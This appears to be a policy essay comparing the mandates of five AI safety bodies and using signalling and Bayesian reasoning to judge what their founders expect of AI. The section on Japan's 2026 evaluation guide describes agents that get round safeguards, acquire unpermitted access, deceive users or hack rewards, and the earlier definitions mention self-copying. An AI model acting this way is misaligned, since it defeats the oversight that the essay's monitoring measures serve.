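# What the mandates of AI safety institutes in Japan, Canada, France, Australia and the EU show about expected AI capability

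## The five bodies and how they came about

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies, tests or advises on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its staff write guidance and run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Most institutes have no power to regulate. If an institute finds that a new model can help a novice break into a bank's computers, it can warn the developer and the government, but some other authority has to act on the warning. The *Mission Statement* (2024) of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the first international network of these bodies, similarly describes its members as technical organisations that help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them.

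Between early 2024 and late 2025, Japan, Canada, France, Australia and the European Union (EU) each founded or announced a public body to study or supervise advanced AI. Four are safety institutes in the ordinary sense, and the EU's is a regulator that does some of the same work. Each has a mandate, meaning the tasks and limits its government has set in founding documents, laws and later instructions.

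### Frontier AI, loss of control and capability expectations

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. The official definition is in the *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. It covers highly capable models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as well as some narrow systems that could do comparable harm. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (McGuirk, 2026) reports that Australian officials define it more briefly as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability.

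Both definitions depend on the date. A model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026, and a mandate to study "frontier AI" covers whatever developers build next. This keeps mandates current but makes them less useful as forecasts, because officials who expect modest improvements and those who expect machines that outperform every human expert can agree to the same wording.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. A severe case would be an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own) copying itself onto computers its operators cannot reach. The governments at Bletchley chose the milder phrase "issues of control".

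A capability expectation is what officials think AI will be able to do, and by when. Sometimes they state one. The Australian government's *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* (2025) records Assistant Minister Andrew Charlton saying at a press conference in November 2025 that any rules made that day would be out of date within six or twelve months. That is a definite view about speed, but it leaves open what AI will be able to do. More often one has to infer the expectation from a decision. A government that pays for a secure laboratory to test whether models can help design a pathogen presumably thinks they already can, or will soon enough to matter.

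### From Bletchley Park to the international network

The five bodies' shared diplomatic background begins with the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. By the UK government's count (2023), 28 countries and the EU, including all five founders, endorsed the summit's declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause serious harm and that nobody fully understood what those models could do. They also committed to building public-sector capability for testing and resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, but the declaration does not contain the word "institute".

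On the second day, a smaller group of leaders from ten countries and the EU met with ten companies. According to the UK government (2023), they recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models against national security, safety and societal risks. Mistral AI, from France, was the only one of the ten companies based in the territory of one of the five founders. Officials in Japan, Canada or Australia who wanted to test the strongest models would therefore depend on foreign firms. A modest mandate could reflect that dependence just as well as a modest forecast of AI capability.

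The British and American institutes were the models for the later ones. The UK set up its institute in November 2023, and the US set one up within its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in February 2024 (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). Japan's economy ministry tasked its own institute with cooperating with both from the start. In *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, the French think tank Institut Montaigne pointed to Britain, the US and Singapore when it argued that France had fallen behind.

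Six months after Bletchley, on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU met for a second summit in Seoul. By then, Japan and Singapore had joined the UK and the US in setting up institutes, and the EU had an AI office with a safety unit (Atlantic Council, 2024). In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders supported one another's efforts to create or expand safety institutes and research programmes. They included "supervisory bodies" among these institutions, a term broad enough to cover a regulator. An annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), listed ways the institutes might cooperate, such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building common tests. It also stated a "shared ambition" to form an international network.

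The signatories of the two Seoul texts welcomed institutes and said that they would cooperate, but they accepted no duty to found one and set no deadline, and Australia took eighteen months. Charlton described the commitment more strongly in 2025, saying that Australia had committed itself at Seoul to establishing an institute and was now delivering on that commitment. Because the texts were so loose, a signature at Seoul is poor evidence that a government was alarmed about AI. It does show that, from May 2024, a government without an institute was under some pressure to justify that when the others met.

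The network began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They chose to work together on research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. France and Australia did not yet have institutes when they joined, and "government mandated offices" represented members without one.

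In December 2025 the members met again in San Diego and changed the name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name dropped the word "safety", as MLex noted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The members said in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the name reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and that the science of evaluation had to keep up with the technology. The UK, which had run the secretariat under an American chair, became coordinator. British officials also linked good measurement to public trust, and public trust to adoption and jobs.

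The UK institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gave the same account in February 2026. Its *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the network's work as "re-focused" on the science underlying evaluation. The work since then fits that description. Members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice, written for independent evaluators, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They plan to work on testing AI agents next.

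There is little evidence that the new name means governments had come to expect less danger. None of these statements explains why members dropped "safety", and the reason they did give for the change, the pace of development, suggests, if anything, that they expected fast progress. The change also followed the example of the two founding institutes. The UK had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025, and in June 2025 the US had turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has the same initials, CAISI, as the Canadian institute.

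### The five bodies

**Japan.** Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced an institute in December 2023, the month after the Bletchley summit, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024). It opened on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). METI, the Cabinet Office and the agency founded it by joint announcement, and METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) gives its purpose as examining methods for evaluating AI safety. The OECD's *Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan)* (2026) describes a broader job, "evaluating, testing and improving" the safety of AI systems.

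The Japanese case also shows why the founding documents deserve the most weight, since the official account of the institute's origin later changed. In 2024 METI attributed the launch to growing international interest in AI safety. In August 2025 the institute traced its origin to the UK summit and the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's 2023 principles and code of conduct for AI developers. In its overview the following July, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) named only the Hiroshima process.

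**The European Union.** The European Commission set up the European AI Office through its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), which took effect on 21 February 2024, a week after the Japanese launch. The Office's main purpose is to implement and enforce the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The Commission brought the decision into force "as a matter of urgency", before legislators had formally adopted the Act, so that preparations could start. The recitals, which give the decision's reasons, refer to the G7 code of conduct but not to Bletchley.

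**Canada.** François-Philippe Champagne, then minister of innovation, science and industry, launched the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (the Canadian CAISI) in Montreal on 12 November 2024. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) presents it as part of a larger AI package in the 2024 federal budget. The institute aims to advance understanding of the risks from advanced AI and to drive the development of measures against them. An office in Champagne's department oversees the research, while the National Research Council and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, carry it out or fund it.

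**France.** The government announced the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, days before Paris hosted the third AI summit. INESIA brings together four existing organisations: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a state centre of expertise on digital regulation (LNE, 2025). The government did not create a new legal structure for it (Campus France, *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs*, 2025). INESIA's purpose is to evaluate and secure AI models and to support regulation. A government dossier, *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), calls it a first in Europe, which is true only if one leaves out the British institute.

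**Australia.** Charlton and Industry Minister Tim Ayres announced the Australian AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025. The Australian government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (2025) gives its purpose as evaluating emerging AI capabilities, sharing information and supporting timely action on risks. The institute is a branch of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and has no statutory powers. According to the department's internal papers, released as *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), officials expected it to start work in April 2026. The institute's *About us* describes it as already at work. The regulator that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced in November 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health website, is a separate project.

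### Why the EU office needs separate handling

The AI Office differs in kind from the other four bodies. It is part of the European Commission's directorate-general for communication networks, content and technology, and its staff evaluate general-purpose AI models, investigate possible breaches of the rules on them, and help prepare the Commission's decisions. The Japan AI Safety Institute's 2025 overview accounts for this difference by describing the office as having functions "equivalent" to those of a safety institute.

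The office's founding decision is much more specific about powerful models than the Japanese or Canadian announcements, and it singles out "very large" general-purpose models with systemic risks. Comparing these documents directly can mislead, because the reference to systemic risks comes from the AI Act, where a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk is a legal category for the most capable models, with extra duties attached. The Commission also had to write down the tasks the law created. Japanese officials had no such law, so their shorter list does not show that they expected less of the technology.

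The office also does much that has little to do with frontier AI. It supports the rules on prohibited and high-risk uses, helps national authorities run regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new systems) and promotes European AI companies. A comparison of concern about advanced models should therefore set the Canadian CAISI's staff and budget against those of the part of the office that evaluates such models, rather than the office's totals. France is also hard to compare because it belongs to the EU, where the AI Office already has the task of enforcing rules on general-purpose models. France therefore had less reason to give INESIA powers of its own.

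### What the dates can explain

Most of these bodies were launched close to an international meeting. Canada announced its institute nine days before the network first met, and France did so in the run-up to its own summit. In November 2025, Australian officials told their minister that the announcement would reaffirm the country's commitments as a signatory of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts, and noted that the network would meet the following week. Because this advice was internal, it is better evidence of motive than a press release. It suggests that diplomacy explains a good deal about when these bodies appeared, and perhaps why some of them exist.

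Diplomacy explains much less about their design. The summit texts didn't specify how much a government should spend, which ministry should be in charge, whether staff should test models themselves or pay academics to study them, or what should happen when a test goes badly. Each founder had to decide these points, and their different choices may show how capable officials expect AI to become.

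## How an institution's design can show what its founders expect

A feature of an institute's design is evidence that its founders expected very capable AI only if governments that expect such AI choose the feature more often than governments that don't. The phrase "frontier AI" is not evidence of this kind, because governments with very different forecasts can all agree to it.

### Bayes' rule

Probability theory has a standard formula for how much to learn from an observation, called Bayes' rule. Let E mean "this government expects very powerful AI soon" and let F be some feature of its institute. Then:

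P(E | F) = P(F | E) × P(E) ÷ [P(F | E) × P(E) + P(F | not E) × P(not E)]

P(E) is the prior, an observer's estimate before seeing the feature, and P(E | F) is the estimate afterwards. The likelihoods, P(F | E) and P(F | not E), are how often governments with and without the expectation choose the feature. If the likelihoods are equal, seeing the feature does not change the estimate.

As an invented example, suppose the prior is that 20 of 100 governments expect very powerful AI. Suppose also that 70% of those governments would use a phrase about loss of control, and that 50% of the others would too, because it is common at summits and commits them to nothing. Then 14 governments that expect very powerful AI and 40 that don't would use the phrase. The chance that a government using it expects very powerful AI is therefore 14 in 54, or about 26%.

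If 30% of the governments that expect very powerful AI would make a large and costly commitment, but only 5% of the others would, then 6 of the 10 governments that make it hold that expectation. The commitment therefore raises the estimate from 20% to 60%, even though most governments that expect very powerful AI never make it. For the same reason, its absence lowers the estimate only to about 16%, since 14 of the 90 governments that make no such commitment still hold the expectation.

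If both features are present and arose separately, combining them gives about 68% with these numbers. Two phrases that officials copied from the same summit declaration should count as one piece of evidence.

Founding an institute is weak evidence that a government expects very powerful AI soon. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines twenty jurisdictions that influence AI policy but host no frontier developer. The twenty include all five founders discussed here, and eleven of the twenty have a safety institute or an equivalent body. If four of the twenty expected very powerful AI soon (the same 20% prior) and all four had founded an institute, they would make up four of the eleven, or 36%. Under that prior, 36% is the most that founding an institute could support, so the useful evidence has to come from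 features that fewer governments share.

### What mandates can reveal through words

Most of a mandate is what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker and bind nobody. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a listener can learn from such statements. A well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who takes an action that affects them both. Unless the two want the same thing, the sender divides the range of possibilities into bands and reveals only which band the truth is in. The more similar their interests, the more the receiver can learn.

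An invented example shows why. An official has a private estimate, from 0 to 100, of how capable AI will become, and the public thinks every value equally likely. The public sets its level of concern at its best guess of the estimate. The official wants that level to be 10 points above the estimate, perhaps because more concern would help the institute's budget. The official can't credibly report an exact number, because an official with an estimate of 50 would report 60 and the public would learn to discount it.

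Officials can still inform the public with two vague words. Suppose they call the prospect "modest" when their estimate is below 30 and "serious" when it is above. The public then guesses 15 on hearing "modest" and 65 on hearing "serious". An official whose estimate is exactly 30 wants the public to guess 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so either word serves equally well. Officials with lower estimates do better with "modest" and those with higher estimates do better with "serious", so nobody has a reason to lie. If officials wanted to push concern up by 25 points or more, every dividing line would give some of them a reason to lie, and the public would learn nothing from the words.

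A phrase in a mandate can be sincere and still be a very imprecise guide to what the founders expect. The Canadian CAISI's concerns include AI systems that may "hinder human oversight". *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* (da Mota and Cass-Beggs, 2024) quoted that wording and still asked whether the institute would put the gravest risks first. The question was justified, because a government worried about badly supervised office software could have chosen the same phrase as one worried about machines that resist shutdown. Endorsements at summits are even less precise. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) counted over twenty countries that affirmed the role of safety institutes at the Seoul summit, when only a handful had one.

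Official statements are still some evidence of what founders expect. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argued that costless statements can be worth believing, though they don't generally lead to efficient results. How much a listener can learn depends on how far the speaker shares their interests. If their interests are identical, the speaker can reveal everything, and if they are directly opposed, the listener learns nothing, an outcome that lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* call "babbling". Officials advising their own minister are closer to the first case than a press office addressing the world is, so internal papers usually deserve more trust than announcements, though not complete trust, because officials may also want a larger team.

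### What makes a commitment costly

The idea of a costly signal comes from labour economics. Spence (1973) asked in *Job Market Signaling* how an employer can judge applicants whose productivity it can't observe before hiring them. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit and others 2. Education to a level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else.

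If that level is 1.5, a less productive worker who studied would end up with 2 minus 1.5, or 0.5, and does better by not studying and taking 1. The same education costs a more productive worker only 0.75, leaving 1.25, so studying is worthwhile. The employer can then tell them apart, and any level between 1 and 2 would also work. If education cost everybody the same, either all the workers would study or none would, and the employer would learn nothing.

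An action is a costly signal only if it is less worthwhile for those who lack the quality it signals, however expensive it is. A million dollars costs an alarmed government and a relaxed one the same, but the alarmed one expects the spending to prevent more harm. Spending is evidence of alarm only if a relaxed government would have thought it a waste.

Spence added that education may bring other returns, such as status, which must also be counted. For governments, these other returns can be considerable. An institute may bring a seat at international meetings and grants for the country's universities, and a minister who expects little from AI might fund one for those benefits alone.

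Spence noted that a job applicant "need not think of himself as signaling". Likewise, a finance ministry that approves money for a testing laboratory isn't trying to convince anyone, which makes its decision better evidence of what it expects. Spence also distinguished signals, which people can alter, from indices, which they can't. A government can choose its institute's budget and remit, but it can't quickly acquire a company like OpenAI. If the lack of such a company explains an institute's design, the design is poor evidence of what the founders expect.

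*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the concept to AI policy. It discusses how governments and firms can use costly signals to make their intentions in AI credible, and warns that signals can be noisy and that openness may conflict with security. It mainly covers deliberate communication between competitors, whereas most of what an institute's design reveals is unintended.

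### Copying

Organisations also resemble one another for reasons unrelated to their founders' beliefs. In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) argued that organisations in the same field grow more alike as rational people try to change them. They described three processes. Under coercive pressure, an organisation conforms to the demands of the state or a body it depends on. In mimetic change, an organisation copies others, typically when its people are unsure what works. In normative change, people with the same professional training carry the same methods from one employer to the next.

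All three could apply to AI safety institutes. Governments that had joined an international network were under some pressure to found an institute, and few officials in 2024 knew how to test an advanced model, so Britain's example was attractive. The specialists they could hire came from a small field with shared tools. Schwab and colleagues found that most provisions on testing across their twenty jurisdictions name a type of test without stating what would count as passing it, which fits imitation under uncertainty.

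Founders are almost equally likely to copy a feature from another institute whether or not they expect highly capable AI. Copying also means that five similar institutes are not five separate observations, since one British decision in 2023 may account for much of what they have in common. Departures from the British model are more informative because someone had to choose them.

### Why a small budget need not mean low expectations

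It is tempting to conclude that a government with a small institute doesn't expect much from AI. A simple break-even calculation shows why that is unsafe. As protection against a harm, an institute is worth its cost if

p × L × r > S

where S is yearly spending, p is the probability that the harm occurs in a given year, L is the loss if it does, and r is the share of that risk that the institute can remove.

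Let S be A$7.45 million a year, close to the funding of the Australian institute, and invent the other values: a loss of A$100 billion, of which the institute can remove 0.1%. If the harm were certain, the institute would save A$100 million. It therefore pays for itself only if p is above about 7.5%. The answer depends heavily on r:

| Share of the risk the institute can remove (r) | Yearly probability of harm that justifies the cost (p) |
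|---|---|
| 1% | above 0.75% |
| 0.1% | above 7.5% |
| 0.01% | above 75% |
| 0.001% | none is high enough |

A government's decision to fund a safety institute depends on how much risk it thinks the institute could remove, as well as on how likely it thinks a disaster is. If a disaster would cost A$100 billion, a government that puts the yearly chance at 50% but thinks an institute could remove only 0.01% of the risk expects to save A$5 million, so it should not spend A$7.45 million on one. A government that puts the chance at 1% and thinks an institute could remove 1% of the risk expects to save A$10 million, so it should. An observer who knew only the two budgets would wrongly conclude that the second government thought a disaster more likely.

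For most of the five founders, r is probably small. Schwab and colleagues describe their twenty jurisdictions as having to govern models built elsewhere, by companies they cannot license or tax. Developers fix a model's capabilities during training, and the strongest models are trained abroad. An institute in Canberra or Tokyo can still help, for instance by warning hospitals and banks about a weakness before attackers exploit it. But if the developer has already had the model tested in London and Washington, another test by a less experienced team may remove very little risk. The EU has more influence than the others because it can make rules for developers that sell in its market, so a small budget there would be harder to justify on these grounds.

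The size of a budget is even harder to interpret than its existence. If companies give an institute the same few days to test a new model whether it has ten testers or a hundred, even an alarmed government has little reason to hire ninety more. The amount spent on safety suggests that officials thought the benefit was at least that large, but it doesn't show how much larger they thought it might be.

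The probability p is the chance of harm, which depends on both how powerful AI becomes and how dangerous powerful AI would be, so it is not a forecast of capability either. A government that is sure AI will soon outperform human experts, and sure that this will go well, has good reason to spend on data centres and little reason to spend on a safety institute. In that case, its spending on computing power may be better evidence of the capability it expects than its spending on safety. A government might also fund an institute because of harms that existing AI can already cause, such as fraud with cloned voices.

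### How researchers have classified the institutes

Several studies sort the institutes into types, but none traces the types back to what founders expected. The best known is *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" of technical government bodies with a clear safety mandate and no regulatory powers, whose work centred on evaluations. It classified the other bodies in relation to this group. The study appeared before Canada launched its institute and France announced INESIA, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Schwab and colleagues' more current classification sorts institutes by who carries out evaluations and what legal force backs those evaluations.

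| Founder | Araujo and colleagues, 2024 | Schwab and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | First wave | The state evaluates and companies take part by agreement |
| EU | Same period as the first wave, but distinct | Binding duties on developers |
| Canada | Potentially similar to the first wave | The state evaluates and companies take part by agreement |
| France | Potentially a new trend | Binding rules come from the EU |
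| Australia | Not covered | Evaluation duties rest on the authority of existing bodies |

Neither study draws conclusions about what the founders expected. Araujo and colleagues say that why the institutes emerged is "beyond the scope" of their work. Where they do explain a difference, they cite resources, talent and access to the leading companies, which they thought made the EU and Canadian bodies unlikely to work at the forefront of evaluation except as partners of the British and Americans. Schwab and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that governments rely on institutions and regulatory relationships they already had.

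*AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports on an expert workshop about the functions that institutes could perform, such as evaluating models. *The AI Safety Institute Network* (Centre for Future Generations, 2024) compares the network's members and cautions that some institutes' stated goals may differ from their visible actions, which is a reason to look at what the institutes do as well as at their founding texts.

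### Rival explanations

Six other explanations could account for much of what the five founders did. Summit diplomacy, copying, industrial policy and insurance could each lead a government that expects little from AI to found an institute. Tight budgets and secrecy can make a government that expects a great deal from AI look unconcerned.

If summit diplomacy explains why an institute exists, it was founded to give a minister something to announce. Araujo and colleagues noted that the first two summits were both key events for news about institutes. An institute founded for this reason should have a busy launch and little to do between summits.

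If founders were copying the British template, they would have kept it even where it suited them badly. A founder's spending money to change the template, for example by funding a kind of research the British institute did not do, would be evidence against copying.

An institute created as industrial policy is meant to help domestic companies sell AI and to reassure the public enough to use it. Araujo and colleagues saw signs of this in France, which gave innovation priority and remodelled the AI Safety Summit as the AI Action Summit. An institute's host ministry, the kinds of tests it runs and whether it aims to promote adoption can help show whether it serves this purpose. Checking that a customer-service chatbot is accurate and polite helps sellers much more than testing whether a model can help make a nerve agent.

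A government whose motive is insurance thinks disaster is unlikely but spends a modest amount to guard against it, as people insure their houses against fire. The break-even calculation shows that this can be sensible when the yearly probability of disaster is 1%. Such a government would probably keep a small permanent team and expand it after a warning. A government that expected very powerful AI within a few years would have reason to build the capacity beforehand, because recruiting specialists and negotiating access to models takes time.

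The simplest explanation for a small institute is a tight budget. A fair test compares the institute's funding with other items in the same budget, because any funding for AI safety may be generous when a government is cutting spending everywhere. If the same government is spending billions on AI infrastructure, lack of money is a poor explanation, although the institute may still be small because it has little influence over foreign developers.

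Secrecy is the hardest to test, because a government that expected AI to transform warfare or espionage might give the work to its intelligence services and publish very little. Da Mota and Cass-Beggs thought that the government-led part of the Canadian CAISI's research would probably include classified projects. Schwab and colleagues left defence and national security out of their survey because outsiders can't distinguish an unpublished instrument from one that doesn't exist. A thin public record is therefore weaker evidence of low expectations where security agencies are involved, as in France, whose cybersecurity agency is one of INESIA's four members.

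## What the mandates say about frontier AI and loss of control

The full phrase governments used at Bletchley was "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which all five founders endorsed before any of them had a safety institute. An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals that the people responsible for it intend. The G7, which includes Japan, Canada and France, had also asked developers in its Hiroshima code of conduct to look for models that copy themselves or train other models.

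Officials who later wrote the mandates could therefore easily reuse strong wording that already existed. The founders differ in whether they put such wording into their own body's mandate and whether they required anyone to act on it.

### A scale for comparing the texts

| Level | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | No reference to frontier AI or to an equivalent such as "the most advanced models" |
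| 1 | A reference to frontier AI or an equivalent |
| 2 | A reference to loss of control or misalignment, in those words or others |
| 3 | A duty on somebody to act on that risk |

Each text gets the highest level it reaches, so a document about keeping control of AI agents is at level 2 even if it never mentions frontier models. The scale does not measure how bad the imagined outcome is, so texts about an agent that deletes a customer's files against instructions or a system that escapes its developer's control entirely are both at level 2.

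Laws, founding decisions and official statements of a body's tasks count as part of the mandate. Technical guides for companies and briefing notes for ministers do not, but they can show what officials had in mind, so the comparison grades them under a separate label. Quotations from ministers and scientists in press releases get no grade. For example, Charlton's remark that Australian rules would be out of date within months was a minister's opinion and did not assign the institute any task.

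### Frontier models without loss of control: Australia and France

Australian officials wrote about frontier models from the start. In the plan attached to its November 2025 submission, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources told ministers it would hire technical experts first so they could start assessing "the risks and capabilities of frontier AI models". It expected in-house testing of frontier AI to be running by 30 April 2026. But the plan's formal objective for the institute is as broad as the one in the public announcement and does not single out frontier models.

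Under the department's February 2026 update, the institute's three objectives were to help the government understand developments in AI, help agencies and regulators respond to risks, and shape the development of advanced AI in line with Australia's interests. One of its four teams would evaluate advanced systems to identify "emerging capabilities, risks and failure modes". A failure mode is any way in which something can go wrong, from a chatbot inventing a bus timetable to a model resisting being switched off, so the phrase does not raise the text above level 1.

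The public description of Australia's AI Safety Institute is more specific than the two submissions about what the technology does. The institute focuses on "advanced and frontier AI models" and gives "AI agents that can act autonomously to pursue goals" as an example. Its research topics include how advanced systems behave when several of them interact. Neither submission mentions autonomous agents in its released text, so the public wording is stronger than the internal wording. But the public page does not mention loss of control, and the dangers it links to agents are data leaks, fraud and cyber threats.

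The absence of the phrase from the submissions is weak evidence because the department blacked out parts of them before releasing them under freedom of information law. The codes beside the gaps refer to exemptions for Cabinet material, internal deliberation and national security. One of the institute's teams also handles contact with the intelligence agencies. The missing passages may discuss loss of control, or they may cover unrelated matters such as recruitment.

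France also reaches level 1, but the key phrase in its mandate is harder to interpret. When the French government announced INESIA in January 2025, it gave the institute three areas of work. The first was "l'analyse des risques systémiques dans le champ de la sécurité nationale", the analysis of systemic risks in the field of national security. The others were supporting the implementation of AI regulation and evaluating models' performance and reliability. LNE, one of INESIA's four members, replaced the first area with "securing advanced models" in its English account.

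Securing a model can mean protecting it from thieves and hackers, which is close to the everyday work of the cybersecurity agency ANSSI. Analysing systemic risks is a different job, which involves studying what the model, or people using it, could do to the country. The two are easy to confuse in French because *sécurité* covers much of what English divides between "safety" and "security".

In the French text, "systemic risk" means threats to national security, and the government did not mention control or alignment. An AI system that acted outside human direction could threaten national security, so INESIA's remit could cover loss of control. But "threats to national security" more naturally refers to cyberattacks, weapons and hostile states, particularly as the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security jointly leads the institute. According to Campus France, the economy ministry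 explained the launch by saying it wanted tools that would make AI secure enough to use in medicine, education, industry and information. The ministry spoke only of "possible risks" in general.

### Japan's move from product safety to the control of agents

Japan began at level 0. METI mentioned neither frontier AI nor control in the provisional task list it gave the institute in February 2024.

The institute's definition of AI safety has a similar emphasis. It describes a state in which people maintain safety and fairness, privacy, security and transparency to reduce the "societal risks" of using AI. Under this definition, a recruitment tool that discriminates against women is clearly unsafe, while a model that suddenly becomes able to design weapons is a concern only because of the harm that someone might do with it.

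A note in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) says that societal risks include physical, psychological and economic harms, and cites the British institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. That document also made it the British institute's mission to prevent rapid advances in AI from surprising the country and humanity, and listed loss of control among four areas for testing. The Japanese guide took only the list of harms. This departure from the British model is notable, but it occurred because the guide is for companies that build and sell AI products, few of which would ever train a frontier model.

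The 2025 guide gives those companies ten things to check, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy and data quality. It mainly covers the direct effects of a system on the person using it. One check is whether a system withholds information that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Autonomous agents appear only in the introduction, as an example of how varied the uses of AI had become.

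The next version, published in Japanese on 7 July 2026 as the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI セーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), adds an eleventh heading, "observation and control", which applies only to AI agents. Observation means monitoring an agent continuously to detect problems, such as steps it has no permission to take. Control means having a way to stop or correct the agent when this happens, which is almost exactly the ability that people lack in a case of loss of control.

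The guide also describes much more alarming risks than before. An agent may drift away from the user's goal as it plans and acts, or become hostile towards the user. It may put finishing the task first, win the user's trust with persuasive answers, and then get round safeguards or acquire permissions it should not have. Elsewhere the guide warns that an agent may deliberately give false answers, or earn its reward in ways its designers did not intend (reward hacking).

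The institute suggests three kinds of checks for each danger. A company should first limit the agent to the files and tools its task needs. It should also be able to observe the agent, for example by logging its actions and detecting when a long-running agent has moved away from its original goal. One suggested check is whether the company can read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out on the way to an answer. In a footnote, the institute notes that some people argue on safety grounds against collecting or keeping this text, and it suggests encrypting the text until there is an incident to investigate. Finally, a person should be able to stop the agent when it does something risky, such as deleting files or raising its own level of access.

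The guide is better evidence of real concern than a phrase copied from a summit text, because the institute's staff put more work into it. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's summary of the guide (2026), they collected more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 publications, sorted them by the part of the agent involved and by impact, and turned them into checks. They also concluded that preventive measures alone would not be enough, so companies should assume that some problems will get through.

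The revision is poor evidence of a forecast, however, because the Japan AI Safety Institute explained it by the recent spread of agent systems, which companies were already selling. The guide is also voluntary for companies and does not change the institute's mandate. It deserves level 2 as guidance.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025*, dated 31 March 2026, came between the two guides. Under the heading "AISI's Unique Situation", the report describes AI as changing "faster than previously thought possible", with companies replacing products every month or quarter and the institute "thinking as we run". It contrasts this with older technologies, which change from year to year and allow steadier policy, and concludes that Japan needs a new way of making technology policy. The passage does not discuss how capable AI will become.

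The same report has the institute's clearest reference to frontier AI. The institute plans to build an environment for independent evaluation of AI, which should lead to "the evaluation of frontier AI abuse". Abuse means people misusing a model, so the phrase is at level 1. Elsewhere, the report cites a 2024 OECD list of ten possible future risks from AI. One is harm from systems whose goals do not match people's preferences and values, but the staff singled out the risk that governance would fail to keep up with change.

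The Japan AI Safety Institute's account of its origin no longer mentions Bletchley, a summit about frontier AI. Officials more likely dropped it to give prominence to the Hiroshima process, which Japan led, than because they had become less interested in extreme risks. The slides that omit Bletchley are from the same month as the guide on controlling agents.

On 14 July 2026 the Japanese cabinet adopted a revised national AI plan. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the plan responds to "serious risks posed by cutting-edge AI models" with stronger measures against cyberattacks. Ministers described hackers with better tools in the same week that the institute's technical staff described agents that deceive their users.

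### Human oversight and alignment in Canada

The Canadian mandate has been at level 2 since the launch. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's official page lists two groups of risks. The first is synthetic content (AI-made text, images or sound), including impersonation and fraud. The second is the development or deployment of systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight". The institute was already using this phrase in November 2024, and it was still on the page after July 2026.

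That continuity means less than it seems to, because the page also still refers to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a name its members dropped in December 2025. Officials seem to have left the text alone rather than reread it and decided they still meant it.

Briefing notes show more clearly how the government's emphasis moved. Question Period is the daily session in which members of the Canadian parliament question ministers, and departments prepare notes with suggested answers. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024), written for Champagne in the month of the launch, lists reserve points in case members pressed him on international cooperation. These include that risks also come from "the challenge of aligning increasingly capable systems with human-set objectives" and that nobody fully understands what AI can do. The background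 section refers to the Bletchley declaration and the need for better alignment as capabilities "evolve unpredictably".

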